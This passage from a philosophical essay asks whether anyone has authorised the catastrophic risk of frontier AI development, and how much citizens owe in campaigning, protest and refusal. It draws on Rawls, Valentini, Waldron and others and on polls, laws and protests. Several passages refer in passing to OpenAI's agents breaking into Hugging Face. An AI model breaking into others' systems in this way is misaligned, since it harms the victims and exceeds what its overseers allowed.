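By this test, some legislatures have authorised AI development in part. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure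 more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

Lawmakers in these places have considered the possibility of disaster and decided to let the companies continue. But the three laws mostly govern how developers manage and disclose risk. None requires a developer to get a licence before training a powerful model, and none sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. A law requiring airlines to publish their safety plans would be useful, but passengers would still want an official to inspect the aircraft before take-off.

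The United States government has done less. Bove reports that the Trump administration has tried to scrap most state rules on AI. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed new laws, but Pointer writes that none is likely to advance soon because Congress is in recess before the midterm elections. In September 2026, major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal and external reviews.

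The accord might make AI safer, but it does little to authorise the risk, because companies can withdraw from a voluntary promise and neither Congress nor the public took part in making it. Similarly, if a landlord and a builder agree to inspect a dangerous crane from time to time, the tenants may be glad of the inspections, but they have not been asked to consent to the crane.

### What the polls show

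A poll can show whether people support their government's policy, though it cannot authorise anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC carried out in late September. It found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace, and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

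Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults in the same week and found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was favoured by 86 per cent and opposed by 9 per cent. This wording is better than a simple question about safety because it mentions a drawback, though it leaves out other possible drawbacks, such as losing ground to China or waiting longer for a cure.

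The recent break-ins do not fully explain these views. Between February and March 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 per cent thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent said too little. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, 74 per cent said no.

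But wanting stricter rules is different from refusing the risk altogether. In September, Quinnipiac offered people four views on the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner can fairly say that most Americans reject the present pace, but not that most want a permanent ban.

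AI also matters less to voters than these figures suggest. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters surveyed named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

These voters may not really believe what they told the pollster, but Jain's title goes too far, because people can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. A voter might put the price of food and the cost of her mother's care first and still want strict rules for AI. She has one vote to cover all these matters, so her choice of candidate is little evidence of whether she accepts the risk. The survey also came before the Hugging Face attack, and opinion may have changed since.

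The figures suggest that elections have done little to authorise AI risk in the United States, though they do not show that voters have tried to stop it and failed. In the NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, so voters who disapproved had no obvious way to express that through their vote.

### The case for the present course

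A defender of the present course can begin by appealing to representative government. Voters elect officials to make decisions, and officials may decide against the polls when they think the public is wrong. Trump has publicly rejected a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and voters can punish him or his party for that policy. If citizens owed obedience only to policies with majority support, they could ignore many laws.

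This is a good reply to anyone who treats opinion polls as votes, but a president's refusal to regulate does not settle whether Congress has approved the risk. An administration may have authority to set policy when there is no law, but approval of a danger to everyone's life seems to require more than that.

The defender can also say that delay harms people. Someone with a fatal disease has not consented to wait for a cure, any more than his neighbour has consented to the risk of AI. The AIDS activists of ACT UP made this complaint when they accused the Food and Drug Administration of approving treatments too slowly. On this view, if the lack of consent counts against developers, it should count equally against a government that delays them.

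A dying man who takes an untested drug mainly risks his own life, so his consent does much to justify the risk. But a company that builds a dangerous AI system for his benefit also risks other people's lives, and he cannot accept that danger for them. Hansson's right protects those other people, and it would take a further argument to show that he has a right to have them run risks for his sake.

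His interests still count when a government decides. About sixty million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in twenty of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about three million more deaths. With a world population of eight billion, a one-year delay would save that many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points.

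That is a small reduction, so the calculation seems to favour delay if AI poses a substantial risk. But the defender may deny that delay would reduce the risk, since the danger might increase if careful companies paused while careless ones continued. The calculation also treats lives as interchangeable, which Hansson's rule does not allow. Even if delay saved more lives overall, a government would owe the dying man a reason for making him wait.

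### Whether one country can approve for the rest

Even if Congress debated AI thoroughly and voted to accept the risk, the vote would not bind a Kenyan, who had no say in it. If an American system killed him, Americans could not justify his death by saying they had followed a fair procedure among themselves.

International law already recognises a version of this complaint. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. A tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. The American claim succeeded even though the smelter was operating lawfully in Canada. The tribunal let the smelter stay open but imposed controls and awarded compensation.

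The case applies only partly to AI, because the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which nobody can yet provide for an AI catastrophe. But Canada and the United States had agreed to let the tribunal decide, which suggests how countries could authorise a shared risk. Governments could set common limits by treaty, each acting for its own citizens.

Requiring every government to agree would bring back the veto. One country could then block another's airports or power stations, or hold up an AI treaty until it got money for something else. Applied between countries, Hansson's rule would instead allow a country to impose some risk on its neighbours if the whole arrangement was fair and their people benefited too. Such an arrangement might include cheap access to new medicines and some influence over the safety rules. Promises of future wealth for the countries that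 own the companies would not be enough.

American officials have their own reason to take foreign complaints seriously. If a Chinese company built a system that might kill everyone, they would hardly accept that Beijing's approval settled the matter for Americans, so they cannot expect a vote in Washington to settle it for people in China or Kenya. An American citizen might therefore respect her legislature's decision as it applies to Americans and still have a duty of justice to press for an agreement that gives foreigners a say.

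## How much the duty can ask of one person

Even if nobody has authorised the risk from AI and imposing it is unjust, a citizen might owe very little, perhaps one vote every few years. The argument for resistance assumes that she can help without sacrificing too much, but philosophers disagree about how much she can be required to sacrifice and whether that limit rises when most other people do nothing.

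### What Rawls's limit leaves

Rawls limits the duty to what a person can do without "too much cost" or, in his other wording, with "little cost". In most democracies, voting or writing to a legislator falls within both limits. A jail term almost certainly exceeds both. A year of full-time work is harder to place, because it may fall within the first limit but not the second.

The limit also depends on who is acting and where. A retired teacher with a good pension can give up a year more easily than a father of three can give up a month. In a country that imprisons its critics, writing a letter of protest may lead to jail.

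Belić (2018), in *On the State's Duty to Create a Just World Order*, notes that Rawls never explains what counts as a small cost or why the duty's costs have to be small. She cites Allen Buchanan's view that, without institutions to settle the matter, we can say only that nobody has to sacrifice her most important interests. On that view, the duty could not require someone to spend years in prison, but it could require her to give up her evenings for a year.

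George Klosko gives a reason to keep the limit low. According to Belić, he argues that people in the original position would not adopt a demanding natural duty because they would expect institutions to deal with large-scale problems. He concludes that the natural duty of justice is too weak to explain why citizens must obey the state. If he is right, the duty never justified conscription, so Delmas cannot use it to argue that resisters may owe as much as conscripts do. But Klosko's reason is somewhat weaker when institutions are failing, which is when people need the reform part of the duty.

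### Valentini's case for a small duty

Many philosophers assume that the reform part turns a state's failures into duties for its citizens. Valentini calls this a "normative bridge" and argues that it tends to give way when injustice is worst. Her subject is distributive justice, meaning the fair division of income and opportunities, and her argument runs as follows:

1. Only institutions can secure a fair distribution, because no individual can control what millions of other people do. An individual's duties of justice are therefore to support, reform or build institutions.
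2. What others can demand from each person as a matter of justice is her fair share of the work.
3. If some people shirk, the victims can complain about the shirkers but not about those who did their share. Justice requires nobody to do more unless a contract or role does.
4. If so many people shirk that one person's share would achieve nothing, justice does not require her to do even that.

Valentini illustrates the third step with a university that cancels classes whenever a lecturer is ill, because its contracts are too rigid for colleagues to cover. Seventy per cent of the staff campaign for better contracts and the rest ignore the matter. With some extra effort, the campaigners could succeed alone. It would be good of them to make that effort, and it may even be their duty, but the students cannot demand it from them as a matter of justice. The students could demand it if covering for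 colleagues were already part of the job. Similarly, a state might have a strong tradition of citizens covering for one another, but she doubts that the United Kingdom does.

For the fourth step, she imagines John, a shopkeeper who wants to support reforms that would reduce poverty. To pay his share, he would have to delay refurbishing his shop. He can be virtually certain that too few people will join him for the reforms to succeed. She thinks it would be inefficient and unfair to insist that he pay anyway.

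Justice therefore requires less of each person as more people ignore it. Valentini qualifies this. Doubt that a campaign will succeed does not alone excuse anyone, and people should usually show that they are willing to help, so that others do not wrongly assume the cause is hopeless. Those who helped cause an injustice may have to campaign even without hope of success, to express regret. And when John keeps his money, the duty of mutual aid can require more of him, such as a larger gift to Oxfam.

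### Whether the argument carries over to risk

The first step fits AI badly. A poor man may have no claim against any particular neighbour until institutions decide who owes him what, but if a company is wrongly endangering him, he already has a claim against that company, just as the sleeper has a claim against the man with the revolver.

This strengthens the case against the developer more than the case against a bystander. The second and third steps still seem right for ordinary citizens. People at risk can reasonably ask a citizen to do her part in getting the state to act. It is harder to see why a company's breach of duty or her neighbours' inaction should increase what she owes them.

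The fourth step excuses fewer people. John can be almost certain that he will fail, but a citizen who reads that 86 per cent of Americans favour independent safety standards for AI cannot be sure that nobody will join her. The poll does not prove that others will, since agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, but on Valentini's account her uncertainty does not excuse her.

Valentini also describes a couple trapped in a cave by a boulder. A group of tourists picnicking outside could easily move it together, but none is willing to help, and each knows the others won't either. She concludes that none of them violates a duty to push, because pushing alone would be useless, although they are all bad people in some sense. If the same held for AI, a whole country could do nothing while the danger grew, and nobody would have violated a duty to campaign.

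Although pushing alone is pointless, one of the tourists could ask the others to help, which is worth doing if it might change their minds. Much political campaigning consists of asking, so a citizen can rarely use other people's indifference as an excuse unless she has good reason to think it is permanent.

Valentini holds that if people who have done their fair share ought to do more, the reason is usually mutual aid. Mutual aid applies equally to equal dangers, so the injustice of AI risk could make a difference only within a person's fair share. After doing her share, a volunteer would have as strong a duty to work on an equally dangerous asteroid as to keep working on AI risk.

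### Doing more than a fair share

Suppose a campaign for an AI safety law needs 100,000 days of volunteer work, and 100,000 people could fairly give one day each. If only 1,000 of them turn up, they could still finish the work by giving 100 days each.

Liam Murphy would say that each of them owes one day. As de Haan and Schwenkenbecher explain in *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, he holds that people must do what would be their fair share if everyone complied, and that this share does not grow when others fail to do theirs. His argument is about beneficence, so it would also limit the duty of mutual aid. Murphy would therefore reject Valentini's view that mutual aid can require some of the other ninety-nine days.

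Taken literally, his rule has the strange result that each citizen owes more for an asteroid than for AI, which is the opposite of what the argument for resistance needs. If imposing AI risk is unjust, developers would not impose it in a world where everyone complied with their duties. Citizens would then have nothing to campaign about, so each one's share under full compliance would be zero. An asteroid would keep coming however well people behaved, so each citizen would still owe something, such as a tax to pay for telescopes.

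A follower of Murphy could treat the developers' conduct as given and consider only whether other citizens comply. A citizen would then again owe only the single day. But he would have to explain why a company's failure to comply can add to her work when her neighbour's failure cannot.

Rescue cases challenge the idea of a fixed share more strongly. David Miller imagines five people drowning in a lake and five bystanders who can each save them. According to Valentini, Miller thinks justice requires each bystander to save one person, and any duty to save a second is humanitarian. She cites Anja Karnein, and Zofia Stemplowska's "Doing More than One's Fair Share" (2016), as reaching different conclusions about such cases.

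There is good reason to doubt that people owe only a fixed share. If one bystander walks away, the person he should have saved is in as much danger as before, and she never agreed to the division of labour. Another bystander who could easily save her should do so, whether we call the duty justice or mutual aid. By the same reasoning, the 1,000 volunteers should probably give a second day, and perhaps a tenth. It is less clear that they should give a hundredth, because Rawls's limit applies to the total burden, not to each day separately. A volunteer also can't be nearly as sure of saving anyone as a swimmer beside a drowning man can.

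De Haan and Schwenkenbecher point out that a citizen's part in a referendum is clear, because she has one vote, but that the work of reforming an institution can seldom be divided into such clear shares. They suggest judging how much a person should do by four factors from Iris Marion Young: her power, her privilege, her interest in the outcome and her ability to act with others. A famous scientist whose calls legislators return would owe more than a student they have never heard of.

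### Which institutions a person must support

Even someone willing to do her share needs to know which institutions have a claim on her. A. John Simmons raised this problem with an imaginary Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers. People in Montana set it up to circulate papers, create jobs and pay unemployment benefits to philosophers, and it distributes these benefits justly. It then expands eastward and sends Simmons a request for his dues. He thinks he owes it nothing, because people "cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just".

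Waldron replies that the institute is just only in the sense that it runs its affairs justly. Justice does not require anyone to give philosophers special help, so Simmons can decline. But if the people in Montana were helping the homeless, justice required more help than the state was giving, and no other organisation was offering it effectively, Waldron says that perhaps we would have to send the cheque. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but suspects that the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice.

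A person therefore has a duty to support an institution only if it meets three conditions. It must do something that justice requires, and do it justly. It must be effective, since nobody has to support an institution that is bound to fail. It must also be legitimate, which for Waldron means that there is a good reason to support it instead of its rivals. That reason can be popular support, or simply the fact that the institution is already in charge.

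Waldron was writing about existing institutions, but his conditions also help assess requests from campaigns. Suppose a group in London emails a schoolteacher in Kenya, far from any frontier developer, asking for $20 towards an international body that would inspect AI companies. If justice requires such a body and the group is the only one with a realistic plan, she may owe it something. If three groups ask her to support incompatible plans and none stands out, she does not owe the money to any one of them.

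The teacher's duty toward existing AI laws is even lighter. Waldron distinguishes insiders, whose claims an institution exists to settle, from outsiders, who only have to avoid undermining it. In 1985, French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, and French officials then obstructed the investigation. They acted wrongly even though they owed New Zealand no allegiance, because everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere. If California's AI law is just, the teacher must not help a company hide an accident from the state's regulators, but she has no duty to help administer the law or pay for it.

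But the reason for dividing the world into insiders and outsiders is weaker for AI. Waldron takes that reason from Immanuel Kant, who thought people must set up common institutions with those they cannot avoid affecting. In disputes over land, those people are mostly neighbours, so national institutions are a sensible start. Waldron adds that institutions must widen as people come to affect one another over greater distances. If an AI developer in San Francisco could kill the teacher as easily as it could kill a Californian, she has as much reason as the Californian to want common rules.

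In a footnote, Waldron allows that outsiders may sometimes justly demand to be treated as insiders. His example is a Bangladeshi who wants a global principle for sharing wealth. The teacher could likewise demand a say in how the world controls AI, but having a right to demand this does not mean she has a duty to spend a year working for it. She has no vote in American elections and gains little from the industry. Her fair share may be to support a treaty through her own government, with a vote or a letter.

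A farmer in Nebraska lives about 2,000 kilometres from San Francisco and may know no more about AI than she does. He probably owes more, because he helps elect a Congress that could restrain the companies.

### Coordinating a duty to create global institutions

Belić notes that the duty to create a global institution leaves open who must act, what they must do, and how much they may have to sacrifice. She argues that all human beings share the duty, but that it mainly requires them to authorise other agents, at present states, to act for them. This makes the duty much less demanding for individuals, since a citizen can fulfil most of it by voting for a government that will negotiate. This approach works less well for people who cannot vote their government out, and Belić thinks others may have a duty to help them gain influence.

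States then have a coordination problem of their own. Philosophers often say that only an authority can choose one plan from many and make everyone follow it. But if states need a world authority to cooperate, they cannot cooperate to create one.

Belić's solution relies on conventions, an idea she develops from David Hume and the American philosopher David Lewis. People can settle on an option without a ruler if that option stands out and each person prefers to do what most others do. She thinks states coordinate in the same way, and that customary international law already provides a convention for making rules that bind them all. Once a suitable practice stands out, each state can tell what its duty is, and a state that ignores the practice can no longer use the lack of a world government as an excuse.

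Suppose ten countries adopt the same safety test for new AI models and companies elsewhere begin to use it. Other governments would no longer have to choose among dozens of proposals, and their citizens would know what to ask them to do. Belić argues that states can have reason to join such a scheme even if a single powerful state starts it.

A bad practice could become established first. If the countries that own the AI companies designed the test, they might make it too easy to pass. *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions* acknowledges a similar objection, that its principles might oblige people to support unjust institutions when better ones are possible. Belić would answer that a convention creates duties only if it helps people do what justice requires. That is the right condition, but governments will disagree about whether a particular test meets it.

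Campaign groups can coordinate individuals in much the same way. Belić and Božac, in *Structural Injustice, Shared Obligations, and Global Civil Society*, argue that such groups turn a vague shared duty into definite goals and, by acting first, show people that others are doing their part. In their view, this leaves individuals less freedom than people tend to think. A person may choose how to help, and to some extent which group to help, but she may not put off helping when the problem is urgent.

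The duty would not require a person to support every group that asks. To qualify for support, a group must respect people's moral equality, involve those it claims to help, and give reasons that the public can share, which excludes unsubstantiated scientific claims. People would therefore have only a weak duty to give time to an AI campaign that presented a disputed forecast as settled.

### What a volunteer's year might achieve

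We can estimate how much a year of campaigning is worth by multiplying four numbers: the people at risk, the chance of catastrophe, the fraction of that chance a law would remove, and the chance that one volunteer's work secures the law. In an invented example, AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, a proposed law would halve that chance, and a volunteer who campaigns for the law for a year has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the reason it passes.

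8,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1/10,000,000 = 20

Her year saves 20 lives in expectation. The answer changes greatly with the inputs:

| Change to the invented figures | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| No change | 20 |
| The chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent | 2 |
| The law removes a tenth of the risk, not half | 4 |
| The volunteer's chance is 1 in 1 billion | 0.2 |
| All three of these changes together | 0.004 |
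| She is equally likely to cause a law that raises the risk by as much | 0 |

The last row describes a real possibility. For instance, even a well-intended law might drive research to a country with weaker rules.

De Haan and Schwenkenbecher suspect that one person's contribution to political pressure is usually too small to matter morally. They ask whether one more person at a Black Lives Matter rally made racial justice any more likely. The calculation shows that a very small chance can matter if enough is at stake, but not that the volunteer has even that chance. Nobody can measure whether her chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1 billion, though her year would be a hundred times as valuable if it were 1 in 10 million.

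The volunteer also differs from John the shopkeeper in what is at stake. Valentini cites an estimate that 4.6 million people in the United Kingdom live in persistent poverty. If John had a 1 in 10 million chance of securing a reform that ended it, he would lift 0.46 people out of poverty in expectation. Someone could understandably call his sacrifice pointless. The volunteer is just as unlikely to make a difference, but her sacrifice is harder to call pointless because she would save 20 lives in expectation.

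Even if she would save twenty lives in expectation by campaigning, that does not determine what she owes, because she may be able to do more good in another way. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. If she could earn $50,000 in the year while living on her savings, she could donate all her earnings and save about ten people, with much less uncertainty. Campaigning saves more lives in expectation on the original figures, but giving saves more if the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent. Either would take a year of her life, which Rawls might well count as a considerable cost.

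If the threat were an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, a deflection programme would halve that chance, and her year had a 1 in 10 million chance of securing the programme, she would again save 20 lives in expectation. The result is the same because none of the four numbers reflects whether anyone caused the danger. Someone who thinks injustice makes AI risk more urgent has to give the injustice a separate weight.

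Real asteroids are much less likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten for AI and one in a million for asteroids and comets. If we treat these as chances of killing everyone and leave the other figures unchanged, a year of her work would save 40 expected lives on AI and 0.0004 on asteroids. On these estimates she should choose AI because the danger is larger, not because somebody is imposing it.

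### When experts disagree about the risk

Ord's estimate is one of many. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent.

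The same institute later brought together people worried about AI and sceptics to spend weeks examining their disagreement. At the end, the median worried participant still gave about a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic about 0.12 per cent. The organisers picked the groups because they disagreed, so the gap overstates the spread among experts in general. All these forecasts are also several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are better evidence that informed people disagree than of how large the risk is now.

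A volunteer would expect her year to save 80 lives if she trusts the worried group, and about half a life if she trusts the sceptics. Averaging the two groups' estimates does not settle the number, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, which gives 40 lives. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5 per cent, which gives 6.

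Disagreement about the size of the risk matters less for governments than for individuals. Even a 0.12 per cent chance that AI kills 8 billion people means 9.6 million expected deaths, which would justify substantial spending on safety tests. It might not justify stopping AI development, since delay can also lead to deaths. So a sceptic and a worried expert could support the same modest law but disagree about whether anyone should give up a year to campaign for it.

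De Haan and Schwenkenbecher describe two further problems. On Schwenkenbecher's theory, people share a duty only if they have reason to agree on what it would be best to do together, so reasonable disagreement can leave them with no shared duty at all. If instead each person must do what she reasonably thinks is best, duties can conflict. One citizen could have a duty of justice to campaign for a halt to AI development while her neighbour has a duty of justice to campaign against it.

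A shared duty to support measures that people with different forecasts can accept, such as independent testing, is easier to defend than a shared duty to support a complete halt. Someone convinced that the risk is 20 per cent may still have a strong personal duty to do more. But she cannot fairly accuse a well-informed sceptic of neglecting his duty merely because he spends one evening on the matter when she spends a year.

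The disagreement does not excuse people who have never looked into the question. A few evenings of reading are a small burden even by Rawls's stricter wording, and a citizen could learn from them whether she has reason to do more.

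## Campaigning for regulation, protesting and refusing to cooperate

A citizen who decides that she has a duty to help reduce AI risk can legally write to legislators, march, cancel a subscription or, if she works for an AI company, resign. These acts do not all serve the same duty. Campaigning for a law carries out the reform part of the duty of justice, because it helps create protection that people lack. An engineer who resigns mainly stops contributing to a danger, and her resignation may not change any institutions.

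### Campaigning for regulation

PauseAI, an international group that began in 2023, campaigns for a pause in the development of frontier AI. In August 2025, its British branch published an open letter in which sixty members of the UK Parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing details of its safety tests, although it had promised at a summit in 2024 to be open about such testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The pledge was voluntary, so the members could only put public pressure on the company to keep it.

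Asking a legislator to sign a letter or back a bill takes an hour or two, which is a small burden even by Rawls's stricter wording. Some evidence suggests that it works. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole chose Michigan state legislators at random and arranged for constituents to call them about a bill against bullying in schools. Those legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than the rest. Because they were chosen at random, the calls probably caused the difference.

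But a few phone calls may have less influence on an AI bill than on an anti-bullying bill, because AI bills have determined opponents and few people spend money to oppose anti-bullying bills. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

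Much AI safety advocacy has taken place out of public view, in government offices, think tanks and AI companies. Transformer links this "inside game" to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Officials can quietly undo policies won this way, which gives campaigners a reason to seek public support as well.

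People can show such support by signing a public letter. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a call by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, to prohibit superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition resembles the collective consent that Häggström asks for. Signing takes only a minute, though, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of what people would give up for the cause.

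In November 2026, American voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This makes it harder to say that voters do not care about AI, although some may have been thinking about how a data centre would affect their electricity bills. Far fewer voters had named AI as a top issue in early summer, but the two questions are too different to measure a change.

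Even so, passing a strong law will be difficult. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as mandatory reports to Congress about AI incidents, might win that many Republican votes.

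These numbers affect what a citizen can usefully do. A voter whose Republican senator is undecided may achieve more with one letter than a voter whose senators already agree with her, though both have the same duty to do their part.

### The employees' letter

Some of the people asking for regulation build AI systems. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

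The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many of them do not want a pause, only the ability to have one later. Their request fits what Valentini calls building, within the reform part of the duty, because no existing body could check whether every company had slowed down.

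The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Within a week, the programmer Simon Willison gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces an early estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The estimate is rough because it relies on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

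Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies' own staff turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all stopped. If AI companies are in that position, a government that can hold them all to the same rule changes each company's choice.

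In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together to pace development. They thought coordinated initiatives were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. About five weeks earlier, employees had asked the government to help make a slowdown possible, and now legislators were asking the companies to coordinate one. Each group had good reasons, since states cannot make treaties and companies cannot police one another. But a danger can easily persist while everyone with some power over it waits for somebody else to act, and citizens can press both the government and the companies.

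Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the statement as too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapse, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising its benefits to commuters. Mowshowitz replies that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. They may both be right, because a mild statement from many insiders can persuade a legislator that the worry is respectable but may also leave her thinking she has plenty of time.

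An employee who signs has done a small part of what the reform part of the duty requires of her as a citizen, but her work as an engineer may still be helping to create the danger she has asked the government to control. She can answer that her company could not safely stop alone. That answer is weaker than it was in July, because a company can evidently slow down a little by itself, even if it cannot stop. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei says that Anthropic has put off training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI had already made similar delays. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

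In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to give the government power to halt development temporarily. It is impossible to tell how much the employees' letter contributed to this request, because the letter came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had called in June for tools to slow AI research.

### Marches and hunger strikes

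Protests against AI have grown quickly. In May 2024, about twenty people joined a PauseAI protest outside a government department in London, as ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reports. In February 2026, a London march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds marched there again in November.

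Protesters marched in San Francisco in March and July 2026. In July, they walked between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* reports over 200 protesters, while rf-news' *San Francisco* reports about 350 and calls the march the largest American demonstration against AI development so far. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, wants an international agreement that includes China to stop training more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones.

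These numbers are small given that most Americans say the danger concerns them. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

A march can serve the reform part of the duty if it makes a law more likely. Its demands affect who can reasonably join. Pull the Plug calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how companies may develop AI. People with very different forecasts about AI could march together more easily for such assemblies than for an immediate halt.

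A few protesters have taken on much heavier burdens. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Days later, Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that Trazzi fainted and stopped after about a week on the advice of two doctors. The other two were still fasting in mid-September. Reichstadter had given a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, but two weeks into his fast Anthropic had not responded publicly.

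Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop only if other companies did the same, which answers the objection that no company can stop alone. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop whatever other companies did, and to use its resources to end the race. He also asked Amodei to explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter can ask for that explanation without forecasting a catastrophe or having a plan for a treaty. Under Rawls's duty of mutual respect, if Amodei's company puts Reichstadter and his children at risk, Amodei owes him an explanation even if he can justify the risk.

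Amodei's long published essays about the risks and benefits of AI are too general to answer a particular person's objection, although he could say that they give his reasons to everybody. Anthropic could have replied in writing without rewarding the fast, even if Amodei feared that meeting one hunger striker would encourage others to starve themselves.

No plausible version of the duty of justice requires a hunger strike. Trazzi's collapse shows the physical danger, and Rawls's limit would excuse people from much smaller sacrifices. The lack of a public reply does not prove that the strikes failed, because hunger strikers often hope to influence the public or a company's staff. Reichstadter spoke of finding ten people of integrity at Anthropic, but nobody seems to have measured whether he influenced anyone there.

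### What studies of protest have found

It is hard to tell whether a protest changes minds, because people protest most where opinion is already moving. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem by studying how rain affected the rallies that supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, and it does not depend on anyone's politics. The researchers could therefore compare places that were equally likely to have rain that day and attribute later differences to the size of the rallies. Where the weather was good, the local movement grew stronger, more people came to share its views, and the Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester brought the party more than one extra vote. Members of Congress with larger rallies in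 their districts also voted more conservatively.

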